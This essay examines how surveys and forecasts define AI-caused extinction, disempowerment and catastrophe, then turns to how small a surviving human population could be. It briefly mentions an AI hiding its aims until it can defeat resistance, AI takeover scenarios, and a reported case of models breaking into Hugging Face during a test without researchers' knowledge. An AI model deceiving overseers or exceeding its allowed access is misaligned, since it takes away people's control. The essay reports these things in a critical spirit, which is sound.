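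On the second part, the two men agreed that a better question would be who controls resources and power. Greenblatt suggested asking whether the AIs in control could easily kill or torture people if they wanted to. Since a friendly AI might also have that ability, he added the condition that the AIs either were not intended as humanity's successors or differ in important ways from what the people who chose them wanted. He regretted that the wording had to be so complicated. A judge would need to know what an AI could do if it wanted to and what its makers would think of it in hindsight, both of which are harder to establish than the number of people alive.

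### "Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, includes loss of control in its surveys without defining it. It has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals four times since 2016. In its best-known question, it asks them how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question doesn't specify a death toll, a minimum number of survivors or, in its general form, a deadline.

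The original 2016 survey instead asked researchers to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, then to divide their probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median of 5% for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Extinction was only an example, so respondents could also count a permanent dictatorship. Each respondent's answers should have totalled 100%, but the five medians add up to just 80% because each median can come from a different person.

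By 2023 the survey had this question and three others that mentioned extinction or disempowerment directly. One was the general question, another added "within the next 100 years", and the third specified human inability to control future advanced AI systems as the cause.

| Survey | Question | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction | 5% |
| 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment, general wording | 5% |
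| 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| 2023 | The same, caused by inability to control AI | 10% |
| 2024 | Extinction or disempowerment, general wording | 10% |

In 2023, the median probability was twice as high for the question about extinction or disempowerment from losing control of an AI system as for the general question about AI causing either outcome. It should have been equal or lower, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause them. Different respondents answered each question, so no individual had to give inconsistent answers. Naming a specific danger may have made it easier to imagine, or the general wording may have led people to forget it.

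*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on which of the four questions they saw. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the mean answer to the general question was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high answers.

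Press reports often left out disempowerment. Gizmodo's headline, *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, presented a median for extinction or disempowerment as one for extinction alone. AI Impacts was a little more careful, and its own summary refers to "human extinction or similar".

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a more basic objection, that framing a question this way promotes the idea of an AI apocalypse. Grace replies to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods. The narrower question got a higher answer, so the wording evidently affected the numbers, which gives the critics some support. But this doesn't show that neutral wording would have produced a median near zero.

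### The survey of December 2024

The newest survey went out in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median answer to the general question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report by the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio. When AI Impacts combined the 1,489 answers to all three versions of the question, the mean was 18.2%. About 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

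The median doubled in a year, while the mean rose by only 2.1 points. This is probably because people tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from one round number to the next when a few people change their answers. In the combined results, about 759 of 1,489 people (51%) answered at least 10%, and a median of at least 10% requires 745. If about fifteen of them had answered 5% instead of 10%, the median would have fallen below 10%. Researchers seem to have become somewhat more worried, but the doubling exaggerates the change.

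The respondents also disagreed widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, with some answers as high as 100%. The 10% median clearly doesn't represent a consensus, but Hanania goes a little too far in concluding that the field can't agree on anything, since at least three-quarters of respondents gave 1% or more.

AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% responded, and 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less at such venues than they used to. The answers were also 21 months old by publication, which is a long time in this field.

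Another result shows how much such answers can depend on definitions. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, but when asked about every occupation becoming automatable, they gave a 50% chance by 2098. The researchers don't know why the gap is so large. If two fairly concrete descriptions of automation can produce dates 56 years apart, a phrase as open as "severe disempowerment" may well mean different things to different respondents.

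### Other surveys with the same wording

Other researchers have reused the question to compare their results with those from a large group of AI specialists. The organizers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard University asked their audience a version of it. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5% and the median was between 40% and 60%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference from the 2023 survey partly to who chose to attend and partly to changes such as an added condition that AI development continue "unimpeded".

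*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an experiment in which 241 AI language models from 33 developers were asked the question. The 10% in its title matches the 2024 survey median, but this is hardly independent confirmation, because language models learn from text that people write, including news reports about these surveys.

In November 2026 the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that AI would cause "the downfall of humanity". According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the survey defined this as advanced AI causing human extinction, or a comparable permanent and serious loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University gave the highest estimates, between 60% and 80%. Others thought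 the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group said too little was known to estimate it.

The 2050 deadline makes this question stricter than the general AI Impacts one, which has no deadline. Some people declined to give a number and, as with the blanks in the 2008 Oxford survey, a median that leaves them out describes only those willing to guess.

### Why these answers yield no ratio

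An extinction-to-catastrophe ratio needs a probability of extinction and a probability of some smaller death toll. The AI Impacts wording supplies neither. Its answer is the sum of two probabilities:

P(yes) = P(extinction) + P(permanent, severe disempowerment without extinction)

A respondent reports only the total. Three invented respondents could all answer 10% and expect very different futures:

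| Respondent | Extinction | Disempowerment, humanity survives | Survey answer | AI kills at least a tenth | Extinction-to-catastrophe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 1% | 10% | 10% | 0.9 |
| B | 2% | 8% | 10% | 10% | 0.2 |
| C | 0.5% | 9.5% | 10% | 1% | 0.5 |

A expects a catastrophe to kill everyone, while B expects most catastrophes to leave survivors. C thinks that if AI takes control, it will probably do so without killing many people. C's survey answer is ten times C's probability of a catastrophe. The two answers are consistent because the survey question also covers disempowerment, which doesn't require a tenth of humanity to die.

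Borrowing the missing figure from another group doesn't help. Dividing the 10% from 2024 by the 12% that AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave for an AI catastrophe by 2100 produces 0.83, which looks plausible. Dividing it by the superforecasters' 2.13% produces 4.7, which can't be a probability. Both calculations combine estimates from different people at different dates, and it is unclear what mix of outcomes the 10% covers.

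The "extremely bad" category from 2016 doesn't show how many survivors AI researchers expect either, because the category next to it, "on balance bad", could cover anything from mass unemployment to a war that kills a billion people. To find out, a survey would have to ask the same respondents separately about extinction and about a stated death toll, with the same deadline for both.

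## Forecasts made in 2026: ten percent and smaller death tolls

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same respondents about two death tolls, a tenth of humanity and fifty people. The questions were part of the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members answer monthly surveys about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. Superforecasters and members of the public also answered the questions.

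The larger death toll is the ten percent threshold, worded to count deaths among people alive at the start of a five-year period. Respondents gave one probability for a catastrophe of that size from any cause and another for one caused by AI. In its summary of the results, the institute calls the second kind "directly caused by AI" in one place and "AI-related" in another. A nuclear war started on a faulty AI system's advice fits "AI-related" much better than "directly caused by AI".

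### Slow and rapid progress

Respondents answered the AI question under two scenarios, so their answers are conditional forecasts. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table gives the experts' medians. Its last row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which cites the same wave but doesn't mention a scenario.

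| AI catastrophe past the ten percent line | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid ÷ slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |
| No scenario stated | 0.3% | 2% | not given |

The institute describes a roughly fivefold increase in risk between the two futures. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. The 2030 forecasts are also the hardest to interpret, because the scenario and the catastrophe both have to happen by 2030. A disaster that killed 830 million people in 2029 would probably stop much of the research and chip production that rapid progress needs. Anyone who assumes that AI surpasses the best humans by 2030 has therefore ruled out some of the worst earlier outcomes.

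In both futures, the experts expect the risk per year to fall after 2050. With rapid progress, their estimate of the total risk rises by four percentage points between 2030 and 2050, or 0.2 points a year, and by five more between 2050 and 2100, or 0.1 points a year. With slow progress, the yearly increase falls from about 0.05 points to 0.02. The experts may think the first decades with very capable AI are the most dangerous, and that a society that survives them will have learned to manage it.

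The forecasts with no scenario lie about a quarter of the way from the slow figures to the rapid ones at both dates for which the institute gives them. Someone who thought only these two futures were possible would need to give rapid progress about a one in four chance to get 0.3% and 2%. The same weight would put the risk by 2100 at about 4%. This is only a rough guide, because medians don't combine the way one person's probabilities do, and the panel's scheme also has a moderate scenario.

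*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objects that an earlier question made respondents choose between only three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. This matters less when a question asks respondents to assume a scenario, because they can answer without believing it. But someone who expects AI in 2030 to be less useful than a capable assistant still has no scenario that matches their view.

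A fivefold difference between two conditional forecasts also doesn't mean that speeding up AI would multiply the risk by five. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* illustrates this with an election. If a bad economy helps one party win, the economy will probably be worse after that party's victories even if its policies do no harm. Similarly, a future with rapid AI progress may also be one in which governments are racing each other and have not regulated AI companies. Some of the extra risk would then come from the race and the lack of regulation, and would remain even if progress were slower. Speed itself may also matter, since optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt.

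Even the forecast for the rapid scenario, 10% by 2100, is slightly lower than the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament without assuming any scenario. But the tournament's median came from about thirty AI specialists, while the 2026 panel includes economists and others who may worry less about AI, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether experts' opinions have changed.

### Two-thirds of the risk

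With rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of one from AI. The institute also divided each respondent's AI forecast by their forecast for all causes. The median of these shares was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress.

Dangers other than AI seem to contribute about the same risk in both futures. With rapid progress, subtracting AI's 10% from the total of 15% leaves 5%. With slow progress, an AI risk of 2% that makes up 30% of the total implies a total of about 6.7%, which leaves 4.7%. The calculation is approximate because it mixes medians and ignores the possibility of two catastrophes in one century. Still, it suggests that AI's share rises because AI becomes more dangerous, and that the experts don't expect very capable AI to do much, on balance, to prevent wars and pandemics. If they did, the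 risk from other dangers would be lower with rapid progress.

The 67% is a share of events, so a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity counts the same as one that kills everybody. The institute's summary mentions no question about extinction, so the wave doesn't show how many of these catastrophes the experts expect most people to survive.

Some writers have nevertheless used the results to answer a question about extinction. A Bloomberg article that Insider.gr reported in Greek is about whether AI will kill us all. Its answer is that nobody knows and that it probably won't, but that the odds are still worryingly high. The article then cites the panel's forecasts of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's people. The institute's September post similarly compares a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, attributed to Anthropic's chief executive Dario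 Amodei, with the experts' 2% chance of such a catastrophe by 2050. Extinction would count as such a catastrophe, so the experts' forecast for extinction could be 2% at most, and the true disagreement is larger than the two numbers suggest.

### Fifty deaths or $100 billion

The panel's lower threshold is an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median probability was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Assuming such an event does happen, experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these chances by the experts' 62% gives an overall probability of roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

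The superforecasters gave the higher figure here, although in 2022 they had been far less worried than AI experts about a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. Their view of AI seems closer to how many people think of aviation or the chemical industry, as likely to cause fatal accidents but not to end civilization. The public may have guessed lower because most people have not thought about how AI could contribute to an accident. Respondents most often named errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people who deliberately use AI as a weapon.

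The word "or" makes the 62% difficult to interpret. For any two events A and B:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Two experts could both put the chance of fifty deaths, $100 billion in damage or both at 62% while expecting different outcomes. One might give 55% to the deaths, 30% to the damage and 23% to both. The other might give 10% to the deaths, 58% to the damage and 6% to both. The first expects AI to kill people, while the second mostly expects expensive failures with few deaths, but they would give the same survey answer.

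In this case the deaths probably account for most of the total. The threshold equates fifty deaths with $100 billion of damage, but few accidents do $2 billion of damage per death. A bridge collapse or train crash could easily kill fifty people and do less than 1% of the required damage.

### The MIT study: a million deaths, or $100 billion, or something comparable

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, uses the same financial threshold but a death toll 20,000 times higher. Its examples of catastrophic harm are more than a million deaths, costs of over $100 billion, and intangible damage to a whole civilization, such as the loss of privacy or democratic norms. According to the press release, GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially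 catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), 272 experts from 37 countries took part.

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers held three rounds in late 2025 and chose a five-year horizon because it was near enough for grounded judgments but still allowed for emerging dangers. The experts considered 24 risks, ranging from discrimination to AI-enabled weapons. For each risk, they divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, in ten areas of harm.

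The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organizations and governments added no new protections. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* lists the five highest: 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18% for the concentration of power, 16.6% for an AI race and 12.8% for false information. With sensible, affordable protections, the estimates stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24. Qazinform's *What catastrophes could AI cause by 2030?* lists two of those five, environmental damage at 12% and inequality and unemployment at 11%.

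Unemployment seems much more likely to cost $100 billion than to kill a million people in five years. Compared with other definitions, the money threshold is low relative to the death toll beside it. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper describes a definition of major AI-enabled terrorism that he and his co-authors took partly from laws on advanced AI. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* collects questions from forecasting sites, including one on the prediction market Manifold about an AI disaster that kills a million people or does $1 trillion of damage before 2070.

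| Definition | Deaths | Money | Money per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Terrorism definition in Harvard Gazette | 50, including serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Manifold question in *Probability of AI-caused disaster* | 1 million | $1 trillion | $1 million |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

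When a threshold sets very little money against each death, as the MIT study's does, the money clause is usually easier to meet. A disaster that killed a million people would almost certainly cost more than $100 billion, so the death clause adds almost nothing to the probability. The MIT forecasts are therefore mainly forecasts of expensive or socially destructive outcomes, rather than of a million deaths.

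The panel's forecasts support this reading. An event that kills a million people or costs over $100 billion would also meet the panel's threshold of fifty deaths or $100 billion, so it can't be more likely than the panel's event. Yet the panel's experts gave about 16% to their event by 2031, from all AI causes together, while the MIT experts gave 21.5% to catastrophic harm by 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone. The intangible harms probably account for part of the difference, because the panel's question didn't include them. The groups may also disagree, and the MIT figures are means, which a few very high answers can raise.

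The MIT definition may also let many small losses add up, whereas the panel asked about a single event. For example, the FBI counted almost $21 billion in losses from cybercrime reported in the United States in 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected $25 billion in 2026 even with slow AI progress. Five years at that level would come to $125 billion. AI has no part in some of those crimes, but a respondent who counted the rest, together with losses in other countries, could reach the MIT threshold without imagining a disaster.

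Financial damage is also harder to define than deaths. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a popular AI model, technology shares lost about $1 trillion in value, and a commenter on *Probability of AI-caused disaster* asked whether that counted as damage. The post's author replied that the rules of the Manifold question didn't clearly exclude it, but that the question's writer probably meant more direct harm from AI. The question could therefore resolve as "yes" because investors changed their minds about which companies will profit from AI.

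Forecasts of harm to democracy can be more specific than this. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast how many of the ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit will class as authoritarian in 2040. There are two now, China and Russia, and the experts gave roughly a one-in-four chance that there will be at least four if AI progress is rapid. Anyone can check the answer in 2040, and because the question is asked separately, it can't be confused with a forecast of deaths.

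*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* uses a threshold based only on deaths, not financial damage. Researchers asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity how likely a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths was. The median forecast was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. If those yearly risks stayed constant from 2027 to 2050, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be 7% in the first case and 30% in the second. The deaths need not come from AI, since the baseline includes attacks and accidents in which it has no role.

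### One number for twenty-four risks

The press release warns against combining the MIT study's 24 probabilities, because the categories overlap and the risks may affect each other. For instance, a cyberattack by a deceptive AI system could fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Treating 18 risks of 10% as independent would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, far higher than any probability the experts gave.

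The University of Queensland (2026) nevertheless announced that the experts saw at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI over five years. This is true, but the minimum for all the risks together should be 21.5%, because any catastrophe from dangerous capabilities is also a catastrophe from AI.

Some press reports changed the definition. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that AI had a 20% chance of acquiring dangerous weapons abilities or doing mass harm "that could kill millions", but left out the $100 billion in losses and the intangible harms. NDTV Profit kept the $100 billion but left out the damage to democracy and privacy. The study's co-author Neil Thompson compared the results with nuclear power and aviation, where he said people would treat risks of this size as intolerable. That comparison is fair for a 10% chance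 of a million deaths, but much less clearly so for a 10% chance of losing $100 billion across the world economy in five years, which an ordinary recession can exceed.

### AI systems as forecasters

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing AI-generated forecasts of AI disasters. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a public dashboard that combines the answers of several leading AI models every week. Each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The questions cover catastrophes from any cause, AI-related catastrophes, biological and cyber risks, and other harms from AI. The models also give forecasts conditional on faster or slower AI progress.

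In the Financial Times, the economist Tim Harford describes AIRO's range as running from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the loss of 10% of the world's population. The lower end equates a life with a million pounds, which is much closer to the Manifold question's figure than to the panel's $2 billion. On this description, AIRO's range ends at the ten percent line and doesn't extend to near extinction or extinction.

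Harford reports that the models gave AI less than a 0.5% chance of killing about a billion people by 2030 and less than a 5% chance by 2050. They gave an 8.5% chance of a catastrophe of any kind by 2050. The panel's experts gave 0.3% and 2% for the billion-death outcome, which are below both limits. This agreement is weak confirmation because the models can look up the panel's results.

How much to trust these models depends on the kind of question. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of eleven Metaculus analyses, found that the site's professional forecasters still beat individual AI systems in May 2026. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that by September an AI had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup and others had taken second and fifth place. But the cup's questions resolve within months, so people can check the answers.

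Astral Codex Ten reports the most doubt about the kinds of questions that matter most in AIRO. About a year earlier, the institute had found AI models significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones, and the specialists Astral Codex Ten spoke to thought the models were still worse than top superforecasters. Telling a model to assume that AI will advance quickly reportedly makes it raise all its AI forecasts without working out what would follow. That would be a serious weakness in a comparison of fast and slow progress, since the forecast risk would rise with or without good reason. Human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and nobody has tested the models over decades.

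### Whether small disasters predict large ones

Harford sees one advantage in AIRO's low thresholds. People can observe small losses, and these "might well tell us something about larger risks". There may be many AI accidents with fifty or a thousand deaths to learn from, but nobody can learn from a series of catastrophes that each kill a tenth of humanity.

The panel's forecasts show how little a single small disaster would teach. Every AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity also kills at least fifty people, so the larger event is nested in the smaller one. For a person who holds both of the experts' medians for 2050:

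P(catastrophe, given a smaller event) = 2% ÷ 62% = 3.2%

Learning only that a smaller event will happen by 2050 would raise this person's forecast of a catastrophe from 2% to 3.2%. The increase is limited because the person already expected the smaller event. A smaller event by 2031 would be more surprising, since the experts gave it a probability of about 16%, so it could raise the forecast more. The forecast would rise to about 13%, the upper limit, if every catastrophe by 2050 followed such an early event, and would rise less if some did not.

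A series of disasters would reveal more, because their sizes would show how quickly disasters become rarer as the death toll rises. Suppose, for simplicity, that a fixed share of the disasters that reach any given death toll also reach ten times that toll, and that the experts' 62% referred only to deaths. Going from 50 deaths to 830 million takes a little over seven tenfold steps. The chance of a ten percent catastrophe by 2050 is then 3.4% if the share is 63%, and 0.13% if it is 40%.

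These two possibilities differ by a factor of 26, but they would look almost the same for a long time. Out of ten disasters with at least fifty deaths, about six would have killed 500 or more in the first case and about four in the second, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Forecasters would need data from many more disasters to tell the two apart, and would still have to assume that the pattern holds for death tolls far beyond any they had seen.

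That assumption is doubtful for AI because small and large disasters may have different causes. A fault in self-driving cars could kill fifty people but not 830 million. A military system that misreads a radar signal might cause either a skirmish or a nuclear war, so small failures of that kind would be better evidence about the risk of large ones. An AI that hid its aims until it could defeat any resistance might cause no accidents beforehand, in which case a decade without accidents would not be reassuring.

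A small disaster could show that AI is more dangerous than people thought, but also make a large one less likely by frightening people into action. Some of the panel's respondents expected warning events to lead to protective rules before any disaster killed a tenth of humanity. Casper hopes that studying an AI-enabled terrorist attack in advance will help prevent the first one, or at least a second or third. Whether a forecaster should raise or lower the long-range estimate after a small disaster would depend on what governments did next.

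AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* objects to putting numbers on the largest risks at all, and argues that forecasts of existential risk from AI don't come from any validated model or method. The essay doesn't reject forecasting in general, and one of its two authors advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and considers it extremely valuable. Forecasts of fifty deaths could in time build a record that answers this objection for small disasters, but the arithmetic above suggests that the record would do much less to answer it for forecasts of the death of a tenth of humanity.

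Forecasters can also choose warning signs by how much they would learn from them, rather than by death toll. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions whose answers would change their views on the risk from AI. An event can be informative without killing anyone. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. Insider.gr reports that the two months around this and similar disclosures may be remembered as the time when the public began to fear an AI catastrophe.

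## What would happen to a surviving population

The thresholds in these forecasts imply very different numbers of survivors: up to 415 million after near extinction, fewer than a million in one version of unrecoverable collapse, and fewer than 5,000 at the extinction line. In the long run, these differences matter mainly if they change humanity's chance of recovering. Biologists have studied how small a population can get before it is likely to die out, but there is much less research on how people would live after losing almost everyone else. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* points out that no university has a department for this, and that governments have little reason to plan for a world in which their own country has probably disappeared.

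### How small is too small

A minimum viable population is the smallest population with a given chance of surviving for a given time. Inbreeding can destroy a smaller one. When most possible partners are relatives, children more often inherit the same harmful gene from both parents, and fewer of them grow up healthy. Small groups can also die out by chance. If a band raises only five children, the chance that all five are the same sex is one in sixteen.

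Geneticists measure the danger of inbreeding by effective population size, which is roughly the number of people who contribute equally to the next generation. It is usually much smaller than the head count, because some people never have children and others have far more than average. An uneven sex ratio lowers it further:

effective size = 4 × fathers × mothers ÷ (fathers + mothers)

With 1,000 mothers and 1,000 fathers, the formula gives an effective population size of 2,000. With 1,000 mothers and only 100 fathers, it gives 364, because half of the next generation's genes come from those 100 men.

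The best-known rule of thumb, which Franklin proposed in 1980, uses effective population sizes of 50 and 500. A size of 50 keeps inbreeding to about 1% per generation, while 500 preserves enough genetic variety for a species to adapt to new conditions, according to *Estimating the Effective Population Size Across Space and Time*, a study of chimpanzees. A population of effective size N loses about 1/(2N) of its variety per generation, so over ten generations, or about 250 years, it loses about 10% at a size of 50 and 1% at 500. Some geneticists want to double both numbers, and others defend the original rule. According to *Population Size in Evolutionary Biology Is More Than the Effective Size*, estimates of the larger, long-term threshold once ranged from 500 to 5,000 but have settled between 500 and 1,000.

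Applying the rule to people requires converting effective size into a head count. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* cites an average across 102 species, in which effective size is about a tenth of the head count. At that ratio, an effective size of 500 requires 5,000 people, which is also the extinction line in the 2022 tournament. This may be where the tournament's unexplained number came from. If the minimum effective size should be 1,000 instead, humanity would need 10,000 people. The ratio for humans may also differ from the average.

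Other biologists estimate minimum viable populations by simulating births, deaths and bad years. Traill, Bradshaw and Brook (2007), in *Minimum viable population size*, collected estimates for 212 species and adjusted them to one standard, a 99% chance of lasting forty generations, which for people would be about a thousand years. *Estimates of minimum viable population sizes for vertebrates* uses the same standard, while Brook, Traill and Bradshaw (2006) used a looser one.

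| Source | Species | Standard | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brook and colleagues | 1,198 | 90% chance of lasting 100 years | 1,377 |
| Traill and colleagues | 212 | 99% chance of lasting 40 generations | 4,169 |
| *Estimates of minimum viable population sizes for vertebrates* | 102 | 99% chance of lasting 40 generations | 5,816 adults |

Much of the difference between such estimates can come from the chance of survival they require and whether they account for inbreeding. In the formula Traill and colleagues used to adjust estimates, raising the required chance of survival from 90% to 99% multiplies the necessary population by about 8.6, and adding inbreeding multiplies it by 3.4. These conversions are rough, because the statistical model behind them explains only about 6% of the variation.

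No single population size therefore separates species that will survive from those that will die out. Traill and colleagues found that traits such as body weight and generation length barely predicted a species' minimum viable population, and concluded that the minimum depends on circumstances. Other ecologists, including Steve Beissinger, have criticized how conservationists apply these numbers. *Not magic, but necessary* (2011), a reply to a critique that Beissinger co-wrote, claims that the critics largely agreed in the end. The medians are only a rough guide for humans, who can store food, treat diseases and deliberately choose partners from other groups.

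Human ancestors may have survived a long period with a very small population. In 2023 Wangjie Hu and colleagues estimated from the genomes of living people that our ancestors fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals roughly 900,000 years ago and stayed near that number for more than 100,000 years. If one in ten individuals was breeding, the total population would have been almost 13,000. Critics replied that the method can show a bottleneck that never happened, and that archaeological sites suggest early humans were widespread at the time. Even if the estimate is right, those ancestors knew how to live off the land, unlike most people today.

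The table below compares the thresholds with the 4,169 median. The last column shows how fast the population would have to grow from each threshold in 2100 to reach five billion people in 3000.

| People alive | Effective size at one in ten | Multiple of 4,169 | Yearly growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 415 million | 41.5 million | about 100,000 | 0.28% |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 240 | 0.95% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 1.2 | 1.5% |

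Populations of 415 million and one million would both be biologically safe, but they would differ in how much knowledge, industry and farming survived. A population of 5,000 would face serious biological problems. These problems grow gradually as the population shrinks, so 4,900 people would be hardly worse off than 5,100.

### Five thousand together or apart

The tournament's extinction question depends only on the number of survivors, but their chance of recovery also depends heavily on where they live. Suppose 5,000 people survive in fifty groups of a hundred that never meet. If one person in ten breeds, each group has an effective size of about ten and loses 5% of its remaining genetic diversity per generation. After ten generations, each group has lost 40%. The same 5,000 people in one connected population would have lost 1%.

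Otters in Wales and England have a milder version of this problem. *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation* finds that many local groups have an effective size of around 50, which puts them at risk of inbreeding even though the overall population is spreading.

Scattered groups have one advantage over a single settlement, because one flood or epidemic can't kill them all. If each of the fifty groups has a 90% chance of dying out, and their fates are independent, the chance that all fifty do is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. By contrast, a single town of 5,000 could disappear in one bad winter. The survivors would do best in groups far enough apart to avoid sharing disasters but close enough to intermarry.

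With so few people, contact would be difficult. If 5,000 people lived in bands of ten, spread evenly over the world's land, each band would have an area about the size of Italy to itself.

### The case for survival

The researcher Luisa Rodriguez has made the most detailed argument that humanity would survive a collapse. She used three cases to examine whether the collapse of food, water, power and government would lead fairly directly to extinction, within about a generation.

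| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Her view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Destroyed infrastructure, nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Destroyed infrastructure, severe but temporary cooling | Fairly unlikely |

In the first case, Rodriguez doubts that civilization would collapse everywhere. If it did, the remaining food and other supplies would last billions of people only several months to a year. She expects hunger and fighting to reduce the four billion survivors to between 10 and 100 million, and the supplies still left could then last up to a decade, or possibly longer. During this "grace period" people could learn to farm, hunt and fish. Between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming, so many survivors would already have most of the skills they needed.

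A nuclear winter would make farming impossible in much of the world, but Rodriguez expects it to last at most ten years and to be much milder in the Southern Hemisphere. People in places such as New Zealand and Australia could probably still grow food. With only 800,000 survivors, supplies would spoil before they ran out. The main question then is whether small groups would find each other. Rodriguez thinks they would, because people would gather at water sources, roads and abandoned cities, and could also light fires on high ground or repair radios.

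Rodriguez's main argument is a calculation. If n independent groups each have a probability p of dying out, the chance that they all do is pⁿ. With 800 groups of 1,000 people, even a 99% chance of each group dying out gives only about a one in 3,000 chance of extinction. With 80 groups of 10,000 people, the same 99% gives a 45% chance of extinction. Rodriguez thinks 90% is the highest reasonable figure for a group that large, which lowers the risk to about one in 5,000.

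She estimates that extinction becomes more likely than not between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even without damage to infrastructure or the climate. On this estimate, humanity would probably survive at the near-extinction and one-million thresholds. The extinction threshold of 5,000 is just below her range, so it is a fairly sensible point at which to count humanity as lost, even though some groups that small would recover.

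Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population at 100 to 1,000 people, far below the medians for other species. She is mostly concerned with genetic variety, whereas the higher figures also require a population to survive a long series of bad years. A commenter on her post traced the low figure to a paper noting that groups of about seventy people seem to have colonized Polynesia and the Americas. Rodriguez adds that about ten million Ashkenazi Jews descend from some 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. These examples show that a small group can succeed, but the small groups that died out left no descendants to study. The Ashkenazi founders also lived among much larger populations with working farms and towns.

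### Objections from both sides

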